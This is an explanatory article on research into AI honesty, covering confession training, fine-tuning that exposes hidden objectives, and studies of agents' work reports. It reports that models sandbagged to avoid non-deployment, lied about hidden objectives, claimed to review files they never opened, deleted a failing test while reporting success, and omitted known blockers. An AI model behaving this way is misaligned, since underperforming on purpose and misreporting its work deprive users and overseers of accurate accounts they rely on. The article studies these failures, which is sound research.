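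Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, the training changed little, because the model already made few false confessions. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent failures to confess in this test were borderline, in that the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit.

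The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether an answer broke an instruction, so developers could add confessions to all their reinforcement learning tasks instead of a few specially designed ones. But OpenAI's experiments were small, and it calls them a proof of concept. Confessions also cover only what the developer asks about. Barak and colleagues gave a separate monitor the model's confession, its chain of thought, or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests were for the influence of a hint or a bias rather than for wrongdoing, so they weren't well suited to confessions.

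*Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead uses supervised fine-tuning on dialogues in which the assistant sometimes answers a factual question incorrectly and admits it when the user asks. The habit of admitting errors carried over to a very different situation, in which the researchers had instructed the model to pursue a hidden objective. Questioning the trained model detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, while the original model lied and scored 0.

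This can be considered multi-turn training because the model learns to judge a reply it gave in an earlier turn. But the training data had taught it to make those mistakes, and someone had to ask about them. The original model in the hidden-objective test also already had the information it was concealing. Like confessions, this method probably makes models report more of the information they already have, without making them better at finding mistakes they have missed.

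### What agents leave out of their reports

Users must take more on trust from an agent than from a single answer, because a short final message may describe hours of work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

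Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file. Letting agents delegate to subagents increased the number of files they covered but did not fix the misleading reports.

Severe cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of software tests deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but told the user that it had converted the tests and marked the task as complete. The two percentages measure different things, because NolanSmyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in tasks designed to reveal such gaps, while Zhang counted only severe cases.

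These omissions are easier to check than most factual errors, because the record shows which files the agent opened. A judge who reads only the final reports may still prefer a false "I reviewed all 40 files" to an accurate "I reviewed 25 of the 40 files". Comparing the reports with the record would remove the false report's advantage without another turn of dialogue.

A model's reports about its work can become less complete from one version to the next, as happened with recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra deceived users much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention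 obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

The models left out obstacles they knew about, according to the system card's overview as summarized in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In most missed confessions, by contrast, the model had not noticed the problem. Mowshowitz doubts that similar scores mean similar safety, because tests become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so its reports in tests may be a poorer guide to its reports in ordinary work.

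The results don't identify which part of training caused the omissions. OpenAI substantially reduced them by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which suggests that the models can report an obstacle but often don't unless prompted.
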